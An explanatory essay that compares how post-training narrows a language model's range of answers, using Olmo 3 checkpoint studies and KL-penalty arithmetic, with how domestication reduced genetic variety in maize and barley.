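# Does post-training erase a language model's behavioral variety or suppress it? A comparison with crop domestication

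## How training and domestication change the frequency of alternatives

Post-training turns a language model from a general predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions. It makes the model more useful but also makes its answers more alike. Over many requests for the same story, opinion or solution, an assistant produces fewer distinct kinds of answer than the model that came before it. The missing kinds may be gone, or they may only have become rare. This matters in practice because a better-worded prompt may bring back a rare answer, but recovering a lost one requires new training or an older copy of the model.

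Crop scientists have studied the same question for much longer. Early farmers turned wild plants into crops by sowing seed from only some plants, and most crops now carry less genetic variety than their wild ancestors. Geneticists have ways to tell whether a gene variant has disappeared from a crop or survives at low frequency. Breeders have brought variants back from wild relatives, and seed banks keep variants that no farmer currently grows. These distinctions and methods make crops a useful comparison for models, though the comparison holds only in part.

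### The stages of training

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write, it draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are the numbers it uses to compute the probabilities. Even a modest model has several billion weights.

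In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token over a huge body of web pages, papers and code, and each error leads to a small correction. The resulting base model continues a text in any way that the pretraining data makes plausible. After the question "What should I cook tonight?", it may write a recipe, a sarcastic reply, or more questions like those in a magazine quiz. An alternative is a distinct kind of answer that the base model could give to a prompt.

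Post-training usually has three stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents them in unusual detail for the Allen Institute for AI's open model family and lists the data for every step. Training the larger reasoning model took 56 days, with about 47 spent on pretraining and its follow-up stages and the remaining nine on post-training.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers, about 2.3 million of them for the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model. It still uses next-token prediction, but on much narrower data than pretraining. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) proves that this kind of training pulls a model toward the frequencies in its data, as far as the model can express them. So if a kind of answer makes up 2% of the examples, its share of the output tends toward 2%.

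Preference training uses comparisons between answers. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes two main methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one. Developers can also create preference pairs without human judgments. For the Olmo 3 reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues paired an answer from a strong model with one from a much weaker model, over 200,000 prompts, and trained the models to favor the strong model's answer.

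Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards (RLVR) comes last. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program scores each one. A mathematics checker, for example, returns 1 for the correct number and 0 for anything else. Training then raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average. Developers vary the order of the stages. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, an analysis of Olmo 3's energy use (2026), explains that the plain instruction-following version goes through the reasoning version's SFT stage before its own SFT, DPO and RLVR. The institute also trained experimental models by applying RLVR directly to the base model.

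### Alleles, selection and drift

A gene can exist in several variants, called alleles. Many crop plants carry two copies of every gene, one from each parent, so a field of 50 such plants holds 100 copies of each gene. An allele's frequency is its share of those copies. Domestication changed allele frequencies in two ways.

Selection raises the frequency of alleles whose carriers leave more offspring. Wild cereals shatter: their ripe seed drops to the ground, which helps the plant but makes harvesting harder. Hufford, Berny Mier y Teran and Gepts (2019), in *Crop Biodiversity*, explain that early cultivators, partly unintentionally, favored plants with less shattering, less branching and less seed dormancy. Less shattering and less dormancy would have sharply reduced a plant's chances of survival in the wild.

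Genetic drift is random change in how common each allele is. Each generation carries a random sample of its parents' alleles, and when there are few parents, some alleles can end up over-represented and others missing. Drift is therefore strongest during a bottleneck, a period when few plants leave offspring. Hufford and colleagues describe bottlenecks as lowering diversity across the whole genome, while selection lowers it further around the genes that growers favored. Maize, for example, kept most of its ancestor's diversity overall but almost none near one gene that controls branching. Domesticated carrot, however, shows no overall loss of diversity, perhaps because carrots cross freely with one another and have kept crossing with wild carrots.

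Domestication and post-training are both meant to remove some variety. Farmers want seed to stay on the stalk, and people who ask a model what to cook want a suggestion rather than a quiz. Losing the shattering allele from a wheat field or wrong sums from mathematics answers is therefore not a concern. The losses worth studying are incidental, such as a flavor, a flowering time, a style of story or a second valid proof that disappeared although nobody objected to it.

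### Suppressed and erased

Low probability alone does not show whether a model has lost an alternative, and zero probability cannot serve as a test because it never occurs. A language model's last step, the softmax, converts raw scores into probabilities, and *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that it gives every token a probability above zero. Every finite answer that the generation rules permit therefore has a positive probability, including pages of gibberish, so a positive probability reveals very little about what the weights retain.

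A better test is to measure how much training it takes to bring a behavior back. Suppose a post-trained model no longer writes stories with sad endings. A researcher trains it on sad stories, counts how many examples it needs before it writes them reliably, and does the same with a comparable model that never had the ability. If the first model needs 50 examples and the second needs 5,000, the first model's weights still held some of the ability, so the alternative was suppressed, meaning it was rare or hard to call up but still present. If both need 5,000, the alternative was erased.

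The test is hard to run because the comparison model rarely exists. For example, nobody has a large model that learned English fiction without sad endings. Researchers often rely on evidence that is easier to get, such as a prompt that brings the alternative back without further training. This is good evidence of suppression if the prompt doesn't name the alternative. If the prompt fully describes the alternative or gives examples of it, the content may have come from the prompt rather than the weights.

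Whether a behavior counts as erased or suppressed also depends on which prompts and which copies of the model one checks. Sad endings may be missing from the answers to one prompt but appear when it is reworded. They may also be out of reach in one set of weights but intact in a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved earlier in training. The Allen Institute released Olmo 3 checkpoints from every stage, so everything the base model could do survives in at least one stored copy. Users of a commercial assistant whose base model the company never published can work with only one set of weights.

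Crops have matching levels: one plant, one variety, and the whole species with its wild relatives. A plant with two copies of a gene can carry at most two versions, or alleles, of it, so the absence of an allele from one plant is weak evidence that the variety or species has lost it. *Molecular evidence of RNA polymerase II gene reveals the origin*, a study of 212 barley samples, found 21 versions of one gene, only eight of which occurred in the domesticated lines. A breeder cannot get the other 13 by crossing only those lines, but the species still has them in wild plants that can supply them.

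### Reweighting by reward and by fitness

The mathematics is clearest for training with a reward. In the textbook version, developers look for the distribution of answers π that earns the highest average reward without straying too far from the base model:

average of r(y) under π − λ · KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from the base distribution: it is the average, over answers drawn from π, of log(π(y)/π_base(y)). The penalty weight λ sets the price of moving. The distribution that maximizes this expression is

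π*(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/λ)

where ∝ means "proportional to": one divides by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, put r(y) = λ · log(π*(y) · Z/π_base(y)) into the objective. It becomes λ · log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*.

Selection follows the same arithmetic. An allele at frequency p moves in one generation to

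p′ = p · w/w̄

where w is the average number of copies that the allele leaves and w̄ is the average for all alleles in the population. The ratio w/w̄ is the allele's relative fitness. The factor exp(r/λ) plays the part of w, and the total Z plays the part of w̄. One round of reward training can correspond to many generations of selection. With λ = 0.2, an answer whose reward is lower by 1 has its weight multiplied by exp(−5), about 0.0067. An allele that leaves 10% fewer copies than its competitor needs about 47 generations to lose that much ground.

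The first of two consequences for variety is that the optimum keeps equally good answers in the same ratio as in the base model, because their rewards cancel when one probability is divided by the other. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) explain this in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*. The penalty preserves this ratio. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that when reward is the only goal, moving all the probability onto one of several equally good answers is also optimal.

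When λ is small, training also makes answers that score only slightly worse much rarer. Suppose 30% of the base model's stories for a prompt end sadly, and the reward for those stories is lower by 1 than for the rest. With λ = 0.2, their weight falls from 0.30 to 0.30 × 0.0067 = 0.0020, while the other stories keep their weight of 0.70. Dividing by the total gives 0.0020/0.7020, or about 0.29%, which is roughly one story in 350. Sad endings almost disappear even if reviewers only mildly preferred happy ones and would have been content with a few sad ones.

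Reweighting can also increase variety. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a correct answer starts with a probability of 10% and a wrong one with 90%. If the reward multiplies the correct answer's weight by nine, each ends at 50%, and the output is more varied.

Reweighting cannot reduce an answer's probability to zero. It multiplies the probability by an exponential of a finite number, which is always positive, so any answer that the base model could give remains possible. The same is true of selection, except when an allele's fitness is exactly zero. Researchers disagree about whether this prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum leaves every option with some probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the same exponential form for whole problem-solving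 strategies, but gives it as the reason the usual penalty fails to prevent collapse. Both derivations can be right, because an answer can remain possible and still be so rare that hardly anyone sees it, as with the sad endings at 0.29%.

### What a finite sample misses

How often someone will see one follows from a short calculation. If an alternative has probability p, one answer misses it with probability 1 − p. Independent answers multiply, so n answers all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance that it appears at least once is

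1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of seeing at least one sad ending in 16 stories is 1 − 0.9971¹⁶, or about 4.5%. It reaches 95% at about 1,039 stories. The table repeats the calculation for other penalty weights, with the reward gap fixed at 1.

| Penalty weight λ | Probability of a sad ending | Chance of at least one in 16 stories | Stories needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no reward | 30% | 99.7% | 9 |
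| 1.0 | 13.6% | 90% | 21 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 59% | 54 |
| 0.2 | 0.29% | 4.5% | 1,039 |
| 0.1 | 0.0019% | 0.03% | about 154,000 |

The rule also limits what a failed search can prove. Wu and colleagues calculate that if 8,192 answers include no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.037%, at 95% confidence. For 16 answers with no successes, the limit is about 17%, so an experimenter who samples 16 stories and finds no sad ending cannot conclude that sad endings are gone.

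The same rule covers founding plants. Suppose that farmers start a new crop population from 50 wild plants, which carry 100 copies of each gene, and that an allele has a frequency of 1% in the wild. The probability that none of the 100 copies is this allele is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With ten founders, it is 82%. *What does effective population size tell us about loss of allelic variation?* compares this rule with the one for heterozygosity, the chance that two copies of a gene differ. A generation of 50 parents lowers heterozygosity by only 1% on average, but more than a third of the alleles at 1% frequency are lost. Heterozygosity changes so little because it is an average over pairs, which depends mostly on common alleles. Measures of a model's variety that average the difference between pairs of answers also change little when rare answers are lost.

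Training examples are also a finite sample. Riis shows that when a program repeatedly learns word frequencies from a text and then replaces the text with its own output, the frequencies follow the standard equations of genetic drift. A word with frequency p is absent from a batch of M words with probability (1 − p)^M. By the same reasoning, 100 example answers for one kind of request will lack an alternative with a frequency of 1% about 37% of the time. There can also be fewer sources than examples. Roughly three quarters of the 2.3 million SFT examples for the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model have answers from one other model, QwQ-32B. Geneticists correct for a similar problem by using an effective population size, which is usually smaller than the head count.

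The effect of an alternative being absent from a sample differs in each case, though. Fifty founders make up the whole new population, so if they all lack an allele, their descendants will lack it until mutation or a cross with outsiders brings it in. Similarly, in Riis's simplest setting, a word with no copies left never returns. A neural network enters SFT with everything it learned in pretraining, so an alternative with no SFT examples loses probability to the answers that have them, but its probability stays above zero. Drawing 16 stories from a finished model doesn't change the model, so the seventeenth story has the same chance of a sad ending as the first.

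Chance does affect reward training in another way, through the noise that comes from learning on small batches. In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) model this training as selection acting on whole solutions, with that noise added. In their equations for GRPO, a common RLVR method, equally correct solutions have no advantage over one another. Nothing restores the balance after a chance shift, so the proportions wander, as in genetic drift, until a few solutions dominate. In the same analysis, any solution with an early lead takes over under STaR, which retrains a model on its own successful solutions. DPO pushes equally good answers toward equal shares, although noise can upset that too.

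### Where the comparison fails

A crop's alleles are spread across separate plants, so removing one plant doesn't change the DNA of the others. By contrast, all of a language model's behaviors share one set of weights. Training that makes sad endings rarer for one prompt also changes weights used for film reviews, condolence letters and history lessons. It may therefore weaken an alternative that was never rewarded or penalized, while a penalized alternative may survive because other tasks depend on the same underlying skill.

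The formula describes the best distribution when each answer's probability can change freely. A real model's weights do not allow that, so the formula does not guarantee that anything survives in one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested how close training comes to this ideal, using very small models that predict each symbol only from the one before it. Training eight random base models with a KL penalty raised the share of valid outputs from between 25% and 42% to nearly 100%. Variety fell almost to nothing in all eight cases, and the models ended far from the ideal distribution. The same kind of model could have come much closer to it, but only with far fewer valid outputs. These results show that training with a KL penalty can still end in collapse, though models this simple can't show how far a modern system would end up from the ideal.

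The update rule used in training also affects the ratios among equally rewarded answers. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that reward training exactly matches the equation for natural selection under one update rule, the natural gradient, which measures each step by how much the probabilities change. Equally rewarded answers then stay in the same ratio throughout training. When the ordinary gradient is applied to a softmax, probability still concentrates on the best answers, but the ratios among them shift.

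Many developers also leave the penalty out. Ettinger and colleagues, who describe this as common practice, dropped it from Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage because removing it allows freer updates and did not destabilize training. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the variety of outputs keeps declining without a penalty, while a penalty preserves some of the base model's variety but lowers training accuracy. Nicolicioiu and colleagues still defend the formula as an approximation because training starts at the base model and usually stops well before it converges, so the model tends to stay close to its starting point. That is plausible for short runs but less so for long ones. The formula is best read as a description of the direction and strength of the reward's effect.

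Another difference is that models are easier to preserve than crops. A copy of a checkpoint stays identical to the original as long as the file is intact. Seeds age and die even in cold storage, so a seed bank has to grow new plants from time to time to replace them. Each time, the new seeds come from a limited number of parents, so rare alleles can be lost, just as they could when the crop was founded.

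## Maize and its wild ancestor: what was lost, and when

Maize descends from teosinte, a wild grass that still grows in Mexico. Farmers in southern Mexico began domesticating it about 9,000 years ago. *The genetic architecture of the maize progenitor, teosinte* (Chen, Samayoa et al., 2020) describes how the two plants differ. A typical teosinte plant has several long branches and many small ears, which break up at maturity into single seeds in hard cases. A maize plant has one or two short branches, each ending in an ear whose hundreds of bare grains stay on the cob. The two plants can still interbreed, and geneticists can compare them gene by gene.

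Maize could have lost variety at several points in its history. The first farmers may have started with few plants. Later growers carried seed across the Americas, and each new settlement began with a limited number of ears. Maize reached coastal South America as early as 6,700 years ago and the southwestern United States by about 4,500 years ago, according to *The interplay of demography and selection during maize domestication and expansion* (Wang, Beissinger and colleagues, 2017). Modern breeders then made inbred lines by fertilizing plants with their own pollen for generations, until the two copies of nearly every gene matched. Many farmers still grow landraces, locally adapted populations they maintain by saving their own seed. Comparing landraces with teosinte therefore covers domestication and spread but leaves out most of modern breeding.

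### How much variety maize kept

The usual measure of genetic diversity is nucleotide diversity (π), the average share of DNA positions at which two copies drawn from a population differ. Maize has about 83% of teosinte's diversity, according to *A re‐evaluation of the domestication bottleneck from archaeogenomic evidence* (Allaby, Ware and Kistler, 2018), which takes the figure from *Comparative population genomics of maize domestication and improvement* (Hufford, Xu and colleagues, 2012). Hufford, Xu and colleagues also found that modern breeding had hardly changed diversity across the genome as a whole.

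Other averages are much lower, such as the 57.1% in *Genome-Wide Identification and Functional Analysis of the Genes of the ATL Family*. The choice of genes can explain a gap of this size. *Genetic Analysis of Central Carbon Metabolism Unveils an Amino Acid Substitution* compared 28 maize inbred lines with 16 teosinte samples at 17 genes for basic metabolism. Maize had 82% of teosinte's diversity on average, but three genes had kept only about 15%, and six were more diverse in maize. About half of the random genes used for comparison had kept less than 68%.

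A gene's diversity, as measured by π, can rise in a crop without any new alleles because π depends on how common each allele is. If two alleles have frequencies of 90% and 10%, two random copies of the gene differ 18% of the time. If chance then brings both alleles to 50%, two random copies differ 50% of the time.

The result also depends on which plants are compared and which measure is used. *Nucleotide polymorphisms of the maize ZmFWL7 gene* reports π for a single gene, along with a second measure, θ, which counts the positions that vary at all and corrects for sample size. Dividing the paper's values for maize by those for teosinte gives ratios from 17% to 62%.

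| Part of the gene | Maize plants | π, as a share of teosinte's | θ, as a share of teosinte's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding region | Landraces | 58% | 62% |
| Coding region | Inbred lines | 41% | 24% |
| Upstream region | Landraces | 50% | 41% |
| Upstream region | Inbred lines | 29% | 17% |

A rare variant adds as much to θ as a common one but very little to π. The inbred lines have lost more diversity as measured by θ than by π, as expected if rare variants disappeared first.

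Barley shows more directly how an average can hide lost alleles. Here researchers counted haplotypes, which are versions of a stretch of DNA that differ at one or more positions. *Tibet as a Potential Domestication Center of Cultivated Barley of China* (Ren, Nevo and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of seven genes in which 25 wild accessions (separately stored and labelled samples) had 70 haplotypes, while 20 domesticated lines had only 17. Larger samples turn up more haplotypes, but the five extra wild accessions cannot account for the gap. Removing five of the 25 at random would eliminate any given haplotype at most one time in five, so the remaining 20 would still have at least 56 haplotypes on average.

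Ren and colleagues also compared 20 Chinese landraces with 20 wild accessions from Tibet, which they argue are close to the landraces' ancestors. At one gene, the wild plants had five haplotypes and the landraces had two. But the chance that two accessions differ was 68% in the wild sample and 51% in the landraces, a drop of only a quarter. The two remaining haplotypes made up 16 of the 20 wild accessions, so the other three contributed little to that chance. The landrace sample is too small to prove that those three are gone from Chinese landraces, because a haplotype with a frequency of 5% is missing from 20 accessions about 36% of the time, by the same rule as for founding plants.

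### Telling drift from selection

Unlike drift, which affects the whole genome, selection removes variety mainly around the favored gene. Suppose a new allele makes plants easier to harvest. It first appears on one chromosome, next to particular versions of the neighboring genes. Farmers sow seed from the plants that carry it. Plants inherit DNA in long stretches, so the neighboring versions become more common along with the new allele, whether or not they are useful.

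Recombination gradually breaks up these stretches. When a plant makes pollen and egg cells, its paired chromosomes swap segments, and a swap is more likely to separate the new allele from a distant neighbor than from a close one. If the allele takes 1,000 generations to spread, a neighbor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being separated from it each generation has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of staying attached the whole time. If the chance of separation is 1 in 1,000, the probability of staying attached falls to 37%, and if it is 1 in 100, to nearly zero. By the time every plant carries the new allele, the DNA close to it is nearly identical in all of them, while more distant genes still vary. Geneticists call this a selective sweep.

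A well-known example of lost diversity is the region near the branching gene *tb1*, where maize kept almost none. *MaizeSNPDB*, a database of maize DNA differences, shows much lower diversity in the gene's control region in both landraces and modern lines than in teosinte. *Population genomics of Zea species identifies selection signatures during maize domestication* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) identifies 394 such regions, covering 5.7% of the genome. That count is uncertain because the two search methods agreed on only 42 regions, and both selected the top 0.5% of scores, so a different cutoff would have given a different number.

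Even so, selection on a few hundred regions probably cannot explain a loss across the whole genome. When Wang and colleagues estimated the past size of the maize population, leaving out genes that farmers had probably selected made almost no difference. They also compared four maize plants with four teosinte plants, counting the positions where all eight genome copies in a group carried a probably harmful variant. They found 57,881 in maize and 26,947 in teosinte. Harmful variants were no more common near the selected genes than elsewhere, which suggests that drift rather than sweeps spread most of them. Drift can therefore remove the better of two alleles, though some of the alleles missing from these four maize plants may still exist in others.

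*Sequence Validation of Candidates for Selectively Important Genes in Sunflower* reports how the two kinds of loss can add up. Sunflower landraces had lost about 60% of their diversity at genes that farmers apparently selected during domestication, and about 45% at genes that breeders selected only later.

Low diversity at one gene is weak evidence of selection, because drift also removes more diversity from some genes than from others. In the metabolism study, about 14% of random genes had lost as much as the three genes that kept 15% of their diversity. *Natural polymorphisms in ZMET2 encoding a DNA methyltransferase* uses a common test in which researchers simulate the bottleneck without selection, starting from teosinte's diversity, and check whether the real gene lost more than the simulated ones. The result depends on how severe a bottleneck they assume, because a more severe one makes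 large losses more likely even without selection.

The test can also miss selection. *From Many, One* examines a region of DNA that affects how many ears a maize plant grows. Maize has 36% of teosinte's diversity there, within the normal range for unselected genes. But most maize plants have one group of closely related sequences, while most teosinte plants have another. Farmers had apparently favored one version of this region, though it had not fully replaced the others.

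### Alleles that affect traits

Many DNA differences have no effect on the plant, so Chen and colleagues looked for those that do. They crossed and self-fertilized 49 teosinte plants and 40 plants from a maize landrace, then measured 18 traits in the offspring, including height, flowering date and grain weight. They searched for regions of the genome where plants with different alleles differed in a trait. Across the 18 traits, they found 451 such regions in teosinte and 213 in the landrace. For grain weight, the numbers were 52 and 6. Traits such as side branching had a few more regions in the landrace than in teosinte.

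A region can show up in such a search only if the population has at least two alleles there with different effects. Finding fewer regions in maize suggests that in many places only one allele is left, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the bottleneck, selection or both. The number of offspring was almost the same for the two plants (4,455 for teosinte and 4,398 for maize), so it doesn't explain the difference.

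However, the search misses alleles that are rare or have small effects. The regions it found explained only 26% of the variation that parents reliably pass on in teosinte, and 21% in maize. Most of the genetic differences behind these traits went undetected in both plants, so the gap of 238 regions doesn't show how many alleles maize lost.

In *Domestication reshaped the genetic basis of inbreeding depression in a maize landrace*, Samayoa, Olukolu and colleagues (2021) used the same plants to look for alleles that only one parent carried. Rare alleles with large effects mattered more in teosinte than in maize. Teosinte also had more variants that appeared to kill young plants, so some of what maize lost was harmful.

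An allele missing from one landrace may still be common in another. *A conserved genetic architecture among populations of the maize progenitor, teosinte* therefore repeated the comparison with four pairs of populations from four Mexican states. It concludes that domestication radically altered a pattern that the teosinte populations share, so the earlier result is less likely to be peculiar to one landrace. Even an allele that no landrace has may survive in teosinte, and breeders could cross it back into maize.

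### When the loss happened

In the standard account, early farmers took a small sample of wild plants, kept them apart from the rest, and narrowed the group further by choosing which seed to sow. The population grew again later. If this is right, diversity should have fallen sharply near the start and then leveled off. Hufford, Xu and colleagues found that modern maize genomes are consistent with such a bottleneck, but the genomes give only indirect evidence of when it happened.

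Allaby and colleagues looked for the early drop in ancient DNA, which, like a checkpoint, comes from a known earlier stage. They had very few ancient plants, so they measured each plant's heterozygosity, the share of positions where its two copies of the genome differ. Heterozygosity declined steadily in sorghum. Barley grains about 6,000 years old were about as heterozygous as wild barley, and maize about 2,000 years old was often more heterozygous than teosinte. None of the three crops showed a sharp early fall. Allaby and colleagues conclude that the crops lost variety little by little, as farmers replanted only part of each harvest and took seed to new places.

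They also argue that a severe bottleneck would have hindered domestication, because chance overwhelms weak selection in a small population and farmers could hardly have spread the traits that distinguish maize from teosinte. Their calculation uses a recessive allele (one that affects only plants with two copies) with an advantage of 1.5%, a strength of selection that earlier research had estimated for maize. For selection on such an allele to be effective, they find that the effective population size would need to be well above 4,220.

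The ancient maize samples, however, grew about 7,000 years after domestication began, so they cannot show directly what happened in the first centuries. As with the founding plants, heterozygosity can also stay high while rare alleles disappear. With N parents per generation, the expected share of heterozygosity remaining after t generations is (1 − 1/2N)ᵗ, or about 90% for 500 parents and 100 generations. An allele that starts at 1% has ten copies among those 500 plants. A standard approximation, exp(−2k/t), puts the chance of losing all k copies within t generations at about 82%. The ancient DNA is therefore stronger evidence against a severe bottleneck than against a moderate one.

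Mixing among teosinte populations makes the evidence harder to interpret. If every plant in one wild population has only allele A and every plant in another has only allele B, no plant in either is heterozygous. If the two populations then mix equally and mate at random, half of the offspring will be heterozygous. Such crossing after a bottleneck could restore heterozygosity and hide the earlier loss. Allaby and colleagues themselves suggest that several teosinte populations contributed to the most heterozygous maize, in northern Mexico and the United States. Hufford, Lubinksy and colleagues (2013), in *The Genomic Signature of Crop-Wild Introgression in Maize*, found that genes have moved mainly from teosinte into maize.

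The example also supports Allaby and colleagues' criticism of the usual figures. If farmers had domesticated only the population with allele A, the crop would appear, when compared with all teosinte, to have lost allele B, which it never had. Some of the 17% gap between maize and teosinte may therefore be variety that never entered the crop.

Wang and colleagues estimated past population sizes from modern genomes. If a plant's two copies of a stretch of DNA are nearly identical, they probably come from a recent shared ancestor, and many shared ancestors from the same period suggest the population was small then. From 31 landrace plants, they inferred a decline that steepened about 10,000 years ago and lasted roughly 9,000 generations. Diversity also fell with distance from the Balsas River valley, where maize originated, which fits repeated losses as farmers carried seed to new regions. Wang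 and colleagues call this a domestication bottleneck, but a decline that long is closer to gradual erosion than to one sharp drop at the start. The one teosinte population they studied grew over the same period.

In a newer study, *The population genetics of convergent adaptation in maize and teosinte*, Tittes, Lorant and colleagues (2025) used the numbers of rare and common genetic variants to estimate the past sizes of five maize and six teosinte populations in Mexico. All 11 had a bottleneck that began about 10,000 generations ago. Domestication alone cannot explain the bottleneck in teosinte, which stayed wild. Tittes and colleagues suggest that people reduced teosinte's habitat, first by burning vegetation and later by clearing land for farms and settlements.

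The result may conflict with Wang and colleagues' because they sampled teosinte from only one location. The method could also be responsible. Wang and colleagues warn that sampling one isolated population can give a false sign of a bottleneck, and when Tittes and colleagues combined plants from across the range, the bottleneck almost disappeared. However, Tittes and colleagues think this probably happened because each combined sample had only five or six plants.

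If the teosinte population did shrink, a comparison with modern teosinte understates how much diversity maize has lost since domestication, because it leaves out any alleles that both plants have lost. Such a decline would also weaken Allaby and colleagues' case, which assumes that wild diversity has changed little since domestication. Researchers who study language models can avoid this problem by comparing the post-trained model with its base model, if the developer saved it.

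## Olmo 3: where variety is lost between base model and assistant

The Allen Institute released Olmo 3 checkpoints from every stage, so researchers can measure how much variety each stage removes. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measures this for 13 checkpoints with 7 billion weights each. Every model answered each prompt 16 times. The prompts came from 15 collections, usually 500 from each, covering summaries, stories, mathematics, programming, general instructions and questions about values.

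### Three training lines

The Think line learns to write out its reasoning before it answers. In SFT it imitates examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and then it goes through DPO and RLVR.

The Instruct line, which answers without written reasoning, goes through the same three stages with different data. Its SFT stage starts from Think's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model, and uses about 2.2 million examples from other sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

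The RL-Zero line skips SFT and DPO and applies RLVR directly to the base model. Its six versions differ in what they are rewarded for (mathematics, code, following precise instructions, or a general mix) and in how long they are trained. Think and Instruct have three checkpoints each, which brings the total to thirteen with the base model.

Ettinger and colleagues added assistant-style text (instructions and written reasoning) to a late stage of the base model's pretraining to prepare it for post-training. If this text already reduced variety, comparing the base model with the assistant misses that loss, just as comparing maize with modern teosinte misses alleles that both plants have lost.

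### How the study measures variety

The main measure is semantic diversity, or how much the 16 answers to a prompt differ in meaning. A separate model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The score is the average distance between pairs of answers, with 0 for identical meanings and 1 for very different ones. The Vendi score uses the same embeddings to estimate how many of the 16 answers are effectively distinct. Lexical diversity counts different words and short phrases, with a correction for length. Logical diversity uses another model to detect whether sentences in two answers imply or contradict each other. A score above 1 means contradiction outweighs agreement. The researchers removed Think's written reasoning before scoring, so all four measures cover only the final answers.

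Semantic diversity has the same weakness as heterozygosity because it is an average over pairs. Sixteen answers make 120 pairs. If 15 answers are identical and one is completely different, 15 pairs differ and the score is 0.125. The score is the same if every pair differs by 0.125. The Vendi score separates these cases, but it doesn't count alternatives either. It gives about 1.3 to the first set, which has two clearly different answers, and about 2.0 to the second set, which may contain 16 versions of one answer.

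Embeddings are also an imperfect guide to meaning. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked people to rate how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning. The ratings correlated at 0.417 with embedding similarity and at 0.606 with a method that matches the answers sentence by sentence. Qiu, Hu and colleagues used a different embedding model from Karouzos and colleagues, so the correlation for the Olmo 3 embeddings may be higher or lower.

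Any two answers to the same prompt share a topic, which can make them look alike. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that shared topics alone explain much of the sameness in an earlier study. The Olmo 3 comparison largely avoids this problem because the base model answered the same prompts.

### Where the losses fall

The table gives changes in percentage points, with the base model's semantic diversity as 100%, averaged over the 15 collections.

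| Training line | Change from base after SFT | Change at DPO | Change at RLVR | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | −7 | 93% |

The average score falls from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct. In every collection, Think loses more diversity at SFT than at any later stage, with SFT losses ranging from 45% on IFEval (instructions with checkable demands, such as a word limit) to 80% on XSum (very short news summaries). Instruct's −38 combines Think's earlier loss with a partial recovery, and DPO then removes another 23 points.

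Qiu and colleagues found that DPO also made Olmo 3 Instruct more like Tülu 3, another openly documented model. The average embedding distance between the two models' answers fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO, then only slightly further, to 0.164, after RLVR.

The effect of a method depends on the model it starts from. DPO lowers Instruct's diversity by 23 points but Think's by only four, and RLVR lowers Instruct's diversity but slightly raises Think's. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had too little variety left after SFT for later stages to reduce it much. They conclude that the data determines when and how sharply a model loses diversity, but note that both lines end at nearly the same level. This shared endpoint is weaker evidence of a general limit than it appears, because both lines went through Think's SFT stage.

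RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's diversity even though its training had no KL penalty. It also changed much less than the other models. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base model's first answer was correct 56% of the time. The main RL-Zero versions scored between 50% and 61%, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. When another model judged pairs of stories, it chose RL-Zero's over the base model's about half the time, but chose Think's and Instruct's about 97% of the time. RL-Zero may have kept its variety in stories largely because its training did not reward writing them differently. The amount of diversity kept also depended on the kind of reward. The version rewarded for following instructions kept 99%, and the one rewarded for code kept 88%.

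### More varied words, fewer meanings

For stories, Think's lexical diversity rises from 0.23 to 0.80 while its semantic diversity falls from 0.54 to 0.20. This can happen because lexical diversity measures how few phrases the stories share, while semantic diversity measures how far apart their embeddings are. Sixteen stories about a lonely lighthouse keeper who befriends a gull would have high lexical diversity but low semantic diversity if they used different names, adjectives and sentence openings.

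Part of the rise may also come from less repetition within answers rather than from more varied prose. Base models often get stuck repeating a phrase, and because the lexical measure pools the words of all 16 answers, a single story that does this lowers the score. Between the base model and Think, lexical diversity rises in ten collections and falls in five, including GSM8K and both collections that ask for Python programs.

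On PRISM, which covers contested questions about values, Think loses 78% of its semantic diversity, but its logical diversity falls only from 1.09 to 1.04, so its answers sound alike but still contradict one another. Instruct's logical diversity drops to 0.95, just below the level at which contradiction outweighs agreement. Karouzos and colleagues cannot tell whether Think's contradictions come from different points of view or from incoherence. The logical diversity measure also compares first sentence with first sentence, and so on, so reordering the arguments can change the score.

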